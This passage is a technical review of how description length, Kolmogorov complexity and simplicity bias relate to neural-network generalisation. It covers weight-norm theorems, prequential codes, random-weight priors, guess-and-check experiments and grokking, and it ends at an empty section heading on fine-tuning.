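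Varying the size of the network could show how much the correspondence depends on a restriction to simple mappings and how much on the structure of the data. If it depends mostly on the restriction, a larger network should lose the correspondence while still fitting domain B. This happened with faces when DiscoGAN grew from 8 layers to 10, although lost visual detail may explain part of that result. If it depends mostly on the structure of the data, the correspondence should survive in much larger networks. For embeddings, a fair test would also remove the similarity term, because that term restricts the mapping whatever the size of the network.

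In the bound of Goldwasser and colleagues, the error depends on the translator's description length divided by the richness of the source language. Researchers could test this further on several pairs of domains whose target mappings are equally complex but whose contents differ in richness, by finding the network size at which the right mapping is lost for each pair. If shared structure matters, as the theory predicts, the right mapping should survive in larger networks for the richer pairs. If only the simplicity of the mapping matters, all the pairs should fail at about the same size.

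## Description length of a trained network

Engineers can choose a network's size, but the bounds on error depend on how many bits it takes to describe the function the network computes. The stored weights are one description of that function, usually far longer than necessary. Nobody can compute the shortest description, so researchers have looked for quantities that closely track its length and that training could reduce.

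### What a weight costs

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who transmits a network's weights and then its errors to a recipient who has only the inputs. If the two agree on a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the description length of a weight w is a constant plus an amount proportional to w². Minimising the total message length then means minimising the training error plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights. Engineers already knew that this penalty, called weight decay, improves generalisation. Hinton and van Camp consider it a crude form of MDL because every weight is encoded with the same precision, even if some weights could vary widely without affecting the predictions.

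Their own method adds random noise to each weight and lets training adjust the amount. The sender uses random bits to pick an exact value for the weight from the noise distribution. Once the recipient has the correct outputs, they can rerun the training, reconstruct the noise distribution and recover those random bits, so the bits don't count towards the description length. The weight's description length is then the divergence between the noise distribution and the prior. For a weight centred on zero and a prior with a standard deviation of 1, this is about 9.2 bits if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, but less than half a bit if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

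Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) used a related argument to search for flat minima, which are large connected regions of weights where the error stays roughly constant. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) searched directly for short, fast programs that produce a network. On some toy problems these networks generalised better than any found by earlier methods, but large applications were not yet feasible.

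The raw number of weights greatly overstates the information they hold about the data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A plain list of the 50,000 training labels takes 166,000 bits. At 32 bits per weight, a network that classifies 92.9 per cent of test images correctly takes more than 428 million bits, over 2,500 times as many. Compression methods designed for phones still left a network of more than 14 million bits. Anyone who has the images, the training code and its random seed needs only the labels to reproduce the network exactly. Given the images, code and seed, the weights therefore can't contain more than about 166,000 bits of information, however many weights there are.

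### Weight norm and program length

Musat proves that the smallest possible weight norm is closely tied to Kolmogorov complexity in one type of network. The theorem concerns looped transformers. A transformer is the architecture of most language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers again and again, here with one more position of working memory at each step. Such a network can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ, up to some maximum, but the network can have any number of weights. For any p ≥ 1, the theorem states that

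min Σ|w|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the minimum is over all looped transformers that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. Weight decay corresponds to p = 2. A weight of δ or −δ counts as one unit whatever the value of p, and Musat's most economical networks consist almost entirely of such weights. The norm then roughly counts the non-zero weights.

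One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If the norm is N units, at most N weights are non-zero. Neurons whose incoming weights are all zero can be removed, which leaves matrices with at most about N rows and N columns. The program lists the non-zero weights row by row. Specifying each weight's column takes log2 N bits, while the values, the number of entries in each row and the code that runs the network add only a number of bits proportional to N. The whole program is therefore about N log2 N bits long. K(f) can't exceed this length, so N can't be much smaller than K(f)/log2 K(f).

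The other half encodes a program in a network. Suppose the shortest program for f has n bits. The construction sets k weights in a b by b table to δ and the rest to zero. Since all the non-zero weights have the same value, only their positions carry information. There are "b² choose k" possible patterns. If b is about n/(log2 n)², roughly n/log2 n non-zero weights give enough patterns to represent every program of n bits when n is large enough. Two counters, one for rows and one for columns, read the table entry by entry into the network's working memory. A fixed set of other weights then acts as a universal machine and runs the program. The counters need a number of weights proportional to b, which becomes negligible compared with k as n grows.

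For a function with K = 2^20, a program of 128 kilobytes, the formula gives 2^20/20, or about 52,000 units. Lower-order terms still matter at this size. A list of 2^16 non-zero weights at 16 bits each takes exactly 2^20 bits, so the main term in the first half of the proof already gives 65,536 units. For the second half, Musat's choice of table has 2,622 rows and about 387,000 non-zero weights, more than seven times the leading term. With that table, the number of non-zero weights comes within 10 per cent of the formula only once programs reach about 2^377 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A more efficient table might do better, but the theorem describes a limit and shouldn't be used as an estimate for networks of practical size.

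The theorem also concerns only the smallest norm that any network could achieve. Musat shows that with the right strength of weight decay, the network with the lowest penalised loss compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code based on K(f). At that strength, each unit of norm adds about log2 C bits to the penalised loss, where C is the total length of that best code, so 20 bits if C is 2^20. But the proof doesn't imply that training finds this network. A trained network's norm can also be far above its description length. With δ = 1/1,024 and p = 2, a single weight of 1 counts as more than a million units of norm, although it can be written in about a dozen bits.

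Musat also asked whether random weights favour simple functions in the way the universal prior does, and obtained only a partial, negative result. Suppose we draw each weight independently in larger and larger looped networks. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce any output. The first case might still give a sensible prior over functions, but this question remains open. Mingard and colleagues report more encouraging results for networks without loops.

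### Circuits in place of programs

A network without loops runs a fixed number of steps, which makes it more like a circuit than a program. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates a norm for networks built from residual blocks to the size of the smallest binary circuit for the same function, measured by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates.

A circuit can only approximate a function of real numbers, so the size it needs depends on the allowed error ε. Jacot considers functions for which this size grows no faster than ε^(−γ), and concentrates on γ > 2, where halving the error may take more than four times as many gates. This regime is called "Harder than Monte Carlo" because estimating an average from random samples takes four times as many samples to halve the error. In this regime, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of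 their complexities. The set of simple functions is therefore nearly convex, meaning that the average of two simple functions is about as simple. Because of this, gradual adjustment might find small circuits, although the general problem seems to require brute-force search.

The basic version of Jacot's norm is

R = Σ |w| · ‖∂f/∂w‖,

which multiplies the size of each weight by the effect that changing it has on the output. Unlike the sum of squared weights, R doesn't change when a unit's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. R also limits how many connections matter. A random pruning argument suggests that about R²/ε² connections are enough to reproduce the function with error ε. With R = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million connections, whether the original network had ten million or ten billion. The argument ignores higher-order effects of removing weights,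 so the theorem itself uses a more complicated norm that controls them.

Jacot also builds residual networks out of circuits, which gives a bound in the other direction. The two bounds don't match exactly, because translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. Minimising the norm therefore guarantees a circuit no larger than the square of the optimum, apart from constants and logarithms. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows a million. Both bounds also depend on how smooth the function is. A small circuit can compute a step function, but the jump gives the function a large norm.

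Jacot's result covers an architecture closer to common practice than Musat's, but it uses a weaker notion of simplicity, because circuit size, like depth, counts every repetition of an operation. Jacot presents the work as evidence that training carries out a "computational Occam's razor", but proving that gradient descent finds a nearly minimal circuit remains a goal for future research.

### Objectives that are optimal up to a constant

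Instead of relating an existing penalty to program length, one can design a code for the weights with program length in mind. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, look for a two-part code whose best total is, on every dataset, at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. The constant may depend on the codes but not on the data. Apart from such a constant, the best total is then

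min over f of [ K(f) − log2 p(Y | X; f) ],

where p(Y | X; f) is the probability that f gives to the labels Y for the inputs X. A code achieves this if every computable f has at least one setting of the weights with a codeword of about K(f) bits.

No single transformer can satisfy this condition, because its layers and memory are limited. Shaw and colleagues therefore define a family of codes for larger and larger transformers. The family is asymptotically optimal if each code does as well, up to one shared constant, as the best program within the corresponding limits on time and memory. To prove that such a family exists, they use a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights. Most of the weights act as a fixed interpreter, and adjustable tokens in front of the input hold the program, so the code only has to describe the program.

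That code is poorly suited to training because it gives a finite length only to networks that imitate one particular machine. Shaw and colleagues prove that a more flexible code is also asymptotically optimal. It uses noisy weights, as Hinton and van Camp did. The prior for each group of weights is a mixture of several Gaussians, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits to describe. All layers share the same weights, so running the network for longer doesn't lengthen the description. Because the objective is differentiable, one can try to minimise it with ordinary gradient methods.

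They tested it on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The test strings in the last column were longer than the training strings.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
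| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution is more than 3,000 times shorter than the one training found from random weights, and it fits the training labels better. So the objective ranks the two correctly, but the search failed to find the better one. Shaw and colleagues found a likely cause in a simpler network that only had to copy its input. The mixture had collapsed into a single broad bump, which removed the advantage of clustering. The theory also can't rule out other problems with small datasets, because the constant may be larger than everything there is to learn.

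### Networks selected by MDL

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, selected networks by their total description length instead of using gradients. Some of the resulting networks were small enough for formal proofs that they are correct on every input. The tasks included addition and recognising strings of a's followed by equally many b's.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with norm penalties. Its encoding describes a network's units and connections and writes each weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 has a short description because it equals 1/10, while the smaller weight 0.02234 has a long one because it equals 1,117/50,000. A norm penalty instead penalizes 0.1 more because it is larger. In principle, a network with unlimited precision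 could store its whole training set in the digits of one tiny weight.

Because this description length isn't differentiable, Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. For each of six artificial languages, they included one network that already predicted the next symbol with exactly the right probabilities. The table shows how far the selected network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum. The networks in the last column had no penalty, but their descriptions could be at most three times as long as the perfect network's.

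| Language | MDL | Absolute weights | Squared weights | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

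The negative figure is possible because the test set only approximates the language. MDL did best on every language, but it did not always keep a perfect network. For the language with two kinds of bracket, the original network took 579 bits and encoded the training strings in 2,122, a total of 2,701. MDL replaced it with a network of 327 bits that needed 2,130 for the strings, a total of 2,457. When Abudy and colleagues allowed changes only to the weights, the search found a network of 490 bits that matched the optimal loss, for a total of 2,612. The imperfect 327-bit network is therefore the better choice by the MDL rule on this sample. With about twenty times as many strings, and the same number of extra bits per string, the 490-bit network would have the lower total. In the English fragment, the network that MDL selected gave zero probability to some valid strings, and its loss is finite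 only because the test replaced zeros with a tiny positive number.

Abudy and colleagues also started gradient descent from perfect networks for three of the languages, with and without a norm penalty, and all of them moved away from the perfect solution. For the language with one kind of bracket, the test loss rose from 0.8 per cent above the optimum to 1.0 per cent with no penalty, 5.0 per cent with a penalty on absolute weights and 4.4 per cent with a penalty on squared weights. They tried only one strength for each penalty, so weaker ones might do less damage. The encoded length of the weights also grew from 148 bits to about 5,000, but much of this growth comes from the encoding, because almost any gradient step turns a simple fraction into a number with many digits.

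These results don't contradict Musat's theorem. Musat's networks have fixed precision, so a small weight can't contain many digits, and the theorem compares the best networks of any size. Abudy and colleagues show that a norm penalty can be a poor substitute for description length when neither condition holds.

### Prequential codes and regret

A prequential code never transmits the weights. The sender and the recipient share the images, the training code and the random seed. The sender encodes a first block of labels without a trained network, and both sides then train the same network on that block. They use it to encode and decode the next block, train again on everything so far, and continue until the labels run out. If p_i is the probability that the network gives to the i-th label before training on it, the total length is

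L_preq = Σ log2(1/p_i).

The recipient ends up with both the labels and the trained network. Blier and Ollivier encoded the CIFAR-10 labels this way in 45,300 bits, about a quarter of the 166,000 that a plain list needs, using a network that classified 93.3 per cent of test images correctly. The best code they found with noisy weights took 89,000 bits, and its network classified less than 70 per cent correctly.

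The regret of a prequential code is L_preq minus the number of bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels. The first 100 take 1 bit each, the next 300 take 0.5 bits each and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each, for a total of 370 bits. If the final network could encode all 1,000 in 20 bits, the regret is 350 bits. Blier and Ollivier suggested that the prequential code implicitly contains the model, in which case the regret is roughly the number of bits used to describe the model.

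In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang and colleagues measured the regret of 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. They varied depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They compared the regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test data. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in error rate. An earlier estimate of the information that the weights contain about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. On CIFAR-100 the correlations with regret were also above 0.9, although three networks had negative regret, and a description length can't be negative. Strong weight decay had kept these small networks from fitting even a quarter of their training labels.

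The high correlations are less surprising given how regret is calculated. Each block of labels is new to the network that encodes it, so L_preq adds up losses on unseen data, and regret subtracts a loss on training data from that total. Regret per label is therefore much like a generalisation gap averaged over smaller training sets. It may be useful for predicting the final gap without a separate test set, but the correlation alone doesn't show that short descriptions cause good generalisation.

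Yang and colleagues do connect regret to description length in a theorem. Keep the images fixed and let the labels vary at random as they would in nature. Training then produces a distribution T over final weights. For deterministic training, the theorem states that the average regret is at least the average number of bits needed to identify the trained weights under T. It assumes that

Q(labels | images, weights) ≥ T(labels | images, weights),

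where Q is the probability the trained network gives to its training labels, and the right-hand side is the probability of those labels for someone who knows the images and the final weights. This is plausible if the network fits almost perfectly and many different sets of labels would have led to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so thoroughly that the weights reveal the labels. It is also demanding when labels are unambiguous. If each image has only one possible label, the right-hand side is 1, and the network must be completely certain of every training label. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because T has no known formula for realistic training.

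A further theorem uses regret to bound the error on a finite test set, with weights of finite precision and a random split between training and test examples. As published, this bound is vacuous however small the regret, because its code must also specify the split. If there are S possible splits, this takes log2 S bits, so the bound can exclude only outcomes with a probability below 1/S. But if a rule errs on exactly as many examples as the test set contains, the probability that all its errors land in the test set is 1/S. The bound therefore can't exclude a network that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The evidence for regret as a guide to generalisation thus comes from the experiments. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a closely related measure for studying how models learn from further training on a narrower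 task. It subtracts the loss on test data instead of training data.

### The local learning coefficient

Describing the weights takes fewer digits if many nearby settings work equally well, which was the idea behind flat minima. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, make this precise with the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor. Specifying a region of that volume takes about λ log2(1/ε) bits, so a smaller λ means a shorter description.

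Suppose a network has two weights, and moving them by u and v from their trained values raises the loss by u² + v². The settings that raise the loss by at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss rises by only u², these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. When ε is one in a million, the main terms in the description length are about 20 and 10 bits. In general, d weights with no redundancy give λ = d/2. Being able to rescale units without changing the function lowers λ. The small ReLU network has 13 weights but only 10 independent directions of variation, so its λ would typically be 5 instead of 6.5.

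Urdshals and colleagues proved that, for n examples, there is a two-part code about λ log n longer than the ideal code built from the true distribution. The result assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. They then compared λ with practical compression in Pythia, a family of language models, testing models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss had risen by 0.5. Networks with a higher estimated λ needed more levels, and the relationship was nearly linear over selected stretches of training, with an R² of 0.98.

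The fit supports the theory less firmly than that figure suggests. The theory predicts a straight line for bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of levels. Urdshals and colleagues describe the observed line in terms of bits in one place and levels in another, and the two are hard to distinguish over a narrow range. Both λ and the number of levels also rose during training, which alone would produce some correlation. The estimates of λ depend on the sampling method's settings, and nobody knows the true values of λ for networks of this size.

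## Whether training selects simple functions

Ordinary training reduces the loss on the training examples without computing a description length. Yet the networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on seven binary inputs did much better on simple targets than on complex ones. One explanation is that simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, so almost any search that finds a network fitting the data will find a simple one. A rival explanation is that gradient descent itself is biased towards functions that generalise.

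### Drawing networks at random

To separate the effect of training from that of the architecture and initial weights, researchers leave out training. They draw every weight at random, run the network on all possible inputs, record which function it computes, and repeat. The share of draws that produce a function f is its prior probability P(f), which depends only on the architecture and on how the weights are drawn.

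Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Such a network can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions from seven bits to one. If these were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In fact a few functions came up again and again. The function in position r of the frequency ranking had a probability of roughly

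P = 1 / (r · ln 2^128),

which is about 1.1 per cent for the most common function and 0.011 per cent for the hundredth. If the same law holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, probabilities vary by about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution changed this very little.

The common functions were also simple, and a coding argument explains why they had to be. Since every prior is also a code, P gives each function a codeword of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. If c is the number of bits needed to describe the network and the sampling procedure, then K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + c, or

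P(f) ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

A function can therefore be common only if it is simple. The inequality doesn't imply that simple functions are common, or even that the distribution is uneven, because it also holds if all functions are equally likely. It is also very weak for seven inputs, because a plain list of a function's outputs takes only 128 bits, about as much as 16 characters of text, and c is surely larger than that. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version with an estimate of K and two constants that depend on the network. It describes their samples well, but the main evidence for a bias toward simple functions is the samples themselves.

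### What a Lempel–Ziv estimate measures

To estimate K(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues write the 128 outputs as a string, in a fixed order of inputs, and apply a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and counts how many new patterns it needs to build the string from pieces that appeared earlier. A function that copies its first input bit gives 64 zeros and then 64 ones, which takes very few patterns, while a record of coin tosses takes many.

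The estimate errs toward overstating complexity. A string with few patterns has a short description, namely the compressed string and a program to decompress it. A string with many patterns may also have a short description that the algorithm can't find. For instance, the algorithm barely compresses the first million digits of π, though a short program can generate them. For a string of only 128 bits, the decompression program is longer than the string, so the count gives little information about K on any particular machine. It is better to treat the count as a simplicity measure in its own right.

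Valle Pérez and colleagues approximate Kolmogorov complexity with Lempel–Ziv complexity, but note that other approximations give similar results. A function's probability also correlated with the length of its shortest Boolean formula and with two measures of how often its output changes when an input changes. The measures broadly agreed but did not all detect the same regularities. In a larger test, using a four-layer convolutional network and 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers measured complexity by the density of class boundaries near the images. Labellings with fewer boundaries were again far more probable.

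All these measures were fixed without reference to the network. This matters because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, any prior amounts to a simplicity bias when description length is measured with the code built from that prior. Every architecture would therefore favour functions that are simple by its own measure. This argument doesn't guarantee that those functions will also be short in a standard compression format, so it is an empirical finding that they are.

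### Weakening the bias

A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation could still come from some other property of the networks. Mingard and colleagues therefore looked for a way to change the bias towards simple functions while keeping everything else the same. This is hard with ReLU units, because the scale of the weights barely affects the prior over functions, but it does affect the prior with tanh units. They used tanh networks with ten layers, each 40 units wide, and drew the weights from a Gaussian with a standard deviation between 1 and 8. Increasing the standard deviation weakened the bias towards simple functions.

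Even at a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But random draws from these networks nearly always gave complex functions, because there are so many of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each falls as 2^(−K), a random draw is about equally likely to have any complexity. If it falls only as 2^(−0.9K), then adding 100 bits of complexity multiplies the number of functions by 2^100 and divides the probability of each by 2^90, so the more complex group is about a thousand times as likely in total. At a standard deviation of 1, the distribution over K was nearly flat, so the bias was just strong enough to offset the larger number of complex functions.

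The difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues trained each kind of network from 1,000 random starts on half of the 128 inputs. Networks with narrow starting weights most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with wide starting weights most often learned a more complex one. They also tested different complexity limits, discarding every trained network above the limit. Learners without a strong bias toward simple functions did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and got worse as it rose. The strongly biased networks barely changed, since they seldom learned the more complex functions that a higher limit allowed.

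Wider starting weights alter the prior, but they also affect how gradient descent moves, which could by itself explain the extra errors. The best reply to this objection is a prediction that doesn't use gradient descent. It multiplies the random-draw distribution over K by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with error ε fits m training examples, where ε for each K comes from the functions closest to the target. The result matched the main features of the complexities that training produced, for both kinds of network and several targets. The calculation is rough, but this match would be a strange coincidence if the prior had little to do with the outcome.

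Experiments on images give similar but less precise evidence. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs made more errors when their starting weights were spread more widely or the networks were deeper. When Mingard and colleagues corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the networks more strongly biased toward simple functions lost much of their advantage. These results don't show that the prior over functions is a universal prior. For looped networks that can run any program, Musat's preliminary results suggest that the usual weight distributions don't approximate one.

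### Volume in place of code length

The share of weight space that a function occupies can take the place of its code length in the Occam bound. Suppose that networks computing the target occupy at least a share q of the weight space. They fit every training set. A network with true error above ε fits n examples with probability at most e^(−εn), so on average the bad networks that fit occupy at most that share. If we draw a network at random from all those that fit, the chance of a bad one is then at most e^(−εn)/q. Setting this equal to δ gives

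ε = (ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which is the Occam bound with log2(1/q) bits instead of L(f).

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related PAC-Bayes theorem based on the share of random networks that fit the actual training labels. If one network in 2^100 fits 1,000 labelled examples, the theorem limits the average error of the networks that fit to about 8 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of failure. If all labellings were equally likely, only one network in 2^1000 would fit, and the limit would be 51 per cent, no better than guessing. For image networks, they estimated this share with a mathematical approximation because random sampling would take too long to find a network that fits. Applying the result to trained networks also requires assuming that gradient descent picks nearly uniformly among the weights that fit.

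There is a structural reason for q to be large when a small network can compute the target. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, embed the small network in a big one. The connections from the spare units into the small network have to stay close to zero, but the spare units' connections to each other can take almost any value. With a width of 1,000, a depth of 20 and a small network 10 units wide, about 20 million weights are in play, and only some 200,000 of them are tied down. Their theorem says that a random fitting network of width W and depth D has an error of order

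w · d · W · D / n,

where w and d are the width and depth of any small network that computes the target closely enough, and logarithmic factors are left out. The factor d appears because small deviations in the tied-down weights can grow from layer to layer.

Earlier proofs of this kind needed weights that take only a few values. Madhow and Wang allow continuous weights and adversarially corrupted labels. The random network has to fit the corrupted labels too, and the proof shows that the small network could do so with a few narrow spikes added to it. The guarantee is loose, because when a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound on error is of order Wε, where W is the network's width. In a network 100 units wide, corrupting 1% of the labels already makes the bound vacuous. The theorem still shows that a selection rule that does not take simplicity into account can adapt to the size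 of the smallest explanation.

### Guessing against gradient descent

If volume explains why trained networks generalise, random guessing should generalise about as well as training. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a "guess and check" method, which draws all the weights at random until a network happens to fit the training data perfectly. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn between −1 and 1, and the training data were between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Such a network is flexible enough to fit the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images, but the guessed networks had a test accuracy close to that of networks trained by gradient descent.

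Chiang and colleagues conclude that weights which generalise well occupy more volume than weights which don't. Their method is only practical for small samples, because the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the number of images. Random labels would match the correct ones for 16 images one time in 65,536, and for 32 images one time in about four billion. For larger samples they used other searches without gradients, which again generalised comparably to gradient descent but don't test the volume hypothesis directly.

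The comparison matched guessed and trained networks that had similar loss after their weights were rescaled. According to the slides, gradient descent would have done much better without that matching. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that the agreement came from a poor starting point. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce very large outputs. As soon as such a network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero, so training effectively stops. Guessing isn't affected, because rescaling a ReLU network's layers doesn't change its classifications. The table shows their results for telling handwritten 0s from 7s after 16 training images.

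| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and nearly all of them improved. The best solutions must therefore occupy a small part of the region of parameter space that fits the data, but gradient descent still finds them.

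These results partly support both sides. A random network that fits the training data scores 33 points above the 50 per cent expected by chance, without any optimiser. Gradient descent adds more than 13 points, cutting the error rate from 17 per cent to 4. Mingard and colleagues would say that the first gain explains why networks generalise at all, while the second concerns how to make them generalise better. That division is sensible for their purposes, but the second gain is too large to treat as a detail.

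Varying the size of the network helps to separate the optimiser's influence from the architecture's. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks improved under gradient descent and stayed about the same under guessing, so the benefit of width came from the optimiser. Deeper networks did worse under guessing and no better under gradient descent, which they attribute to the architecture. They could test only a few dozen images, so they don't claim that depth is harmful in general. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guessing gets worse with width and better with depth in matrix factorisation, where the learner fills in the missing entries of a table by writing it as a product of matrices. This differs from Peleg and Hein's results, so any general statement about guessing and network size is probably premature.

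None of these comparisons measured complexity. Wider networks trained by gradient descent had larger margins, meaning that the training images lay further from the boundary between the classes. A function with a large margin is simple in one sense, but it can still need a long description.

### Architectures with other preferences

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) show that a preference for simple functions isn't inherent to neural networks. They drew random weights for many architectures with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the image, the degree of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures were closely correlated.

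| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Low at nearly any depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine activations | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections | Lower |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's values) | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplying signals together | Higher |
| Width | None |

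Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its weights directly set the strength of waves of every frequency, and random weights gave what looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but they found the network practically useless. Guess and check, which worked with their ordinary networks, failed with this one. Volume in weight space therefore helps only when the architecture assigns it to suitable functions. Both results also limit what one can credit to gradient descent, since it couldn't make up for an architecture without that preference.

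The preference for simple functions can also be an obstacle. In one task, the network had to decide whether a sum of integers, taken modulo M, fell in the lower part of the range. The answer alternates faster when M is smaller. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they fitted all the training examples and failed on new ones. Some networks with other activations learned all three versions once Teney and colleagues multiplied the input to each activation by a well-chosen constant, which had to be larger for the harder versions. Other activations failed whatever the constant, so matching the target's complexity is not enough. The same adjustment changed whether networks relied on the colour of an image or on the digit in it, an example of how a preference for simple rules can do harm.

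On this account, ReLU units and residual connections became popular partly because they suit the problems people work on. Engineers chose them for their results on many datasets over many years. This history is plausible, and if it is right, people learned from data which biases to build into modern networks before any particular network was trained.

### Simple sequences and simple strategies in language models

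Language models have a similar bias toward simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues found that pretrained models, and even models with random weights, give higher probability to less complex sequences. Teney and colleagues tested the untrained case with the transformer GPT-2. They drew new random weights 1,000 times, and each time they gave the model one token and extended the sequence 100 times with the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's activation function with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, as in the small networks.

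An untrained GPT-2's bias toward simple sequences may come partly from its architecture. GPT-2 uses the same embedding matrix to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens, and residual connections carry the last token's embedding through to the output, so an untrained model has some tendency to repeat that token. Repetitive sequences are simple, but a bias toward repetition is narrower than a bias toward all sequences that short programs can generate.

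Evidence about trained models comes from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers trained on mixtures of tasks with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of those seen in training. The generalising predictor assumes that the task is newly drawn from the distribution that the training tasks came from. A model's outputs were close to a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, and the weights could be predicted from each predictor's complexity and its loss on the data.

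As in the MDL rule, the trade-off is between fit and description length. The memorising predictor has lower loss on the training tasks, but it has to store every one, so its description gets longer with each added task, while the generalising predictor's does not. Suppose storing a task takes 50 bits and having the list of tasks saves 0.01 bits per example. With 100 tasks, memorising gives the shorter total description after 500,000 examples. With 200 tasks, the list is twice as long and presumably saves less on each example, so it takes more than twice as many examples. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the switch from generalising to memorising came later as tasks were added, and that the delay grew more than proportionally. Their framework predicts a transformer's outputs without using its weights, so it supports the claim that transformers behave as if they weighed fit against complexity,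 but it does not explain how training produces that behaviour.

### When a memorising solution gives way

*Grokking* (2022), by Power, Burda and colleagues, describes grokking, in which a network switches from memorizing its training examples to generalizing. A small network trained on part of an arithmetic table soon fits all its training examples but does badly on the remaining entries. Much later, with no new data, its accuracy on those entries rises to nearly 100 per cent. The full table for addition modulo 97 has 9,409 entries. A list of half the answers and the rule for addition fit that half equally well, but the list takes about 31,000 bits and the rule takes one line of code.

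In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) studied networks that memorise their training data first and generalise later. They measured complexity by how far they could compress a network's weights without spoiling its predictions. Complexity rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Weight decay helps to explain the fall. Musat notes that it can bring about the late generalisation on its own, and it still favours smaller weights once the training loss is almost zero. Grokking is therefore good evidence that training can move from a complex solution to a simpler one, but weaker evidence that it does so without a penalty on the weights.

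### General and narrow solutions in fine-tuning

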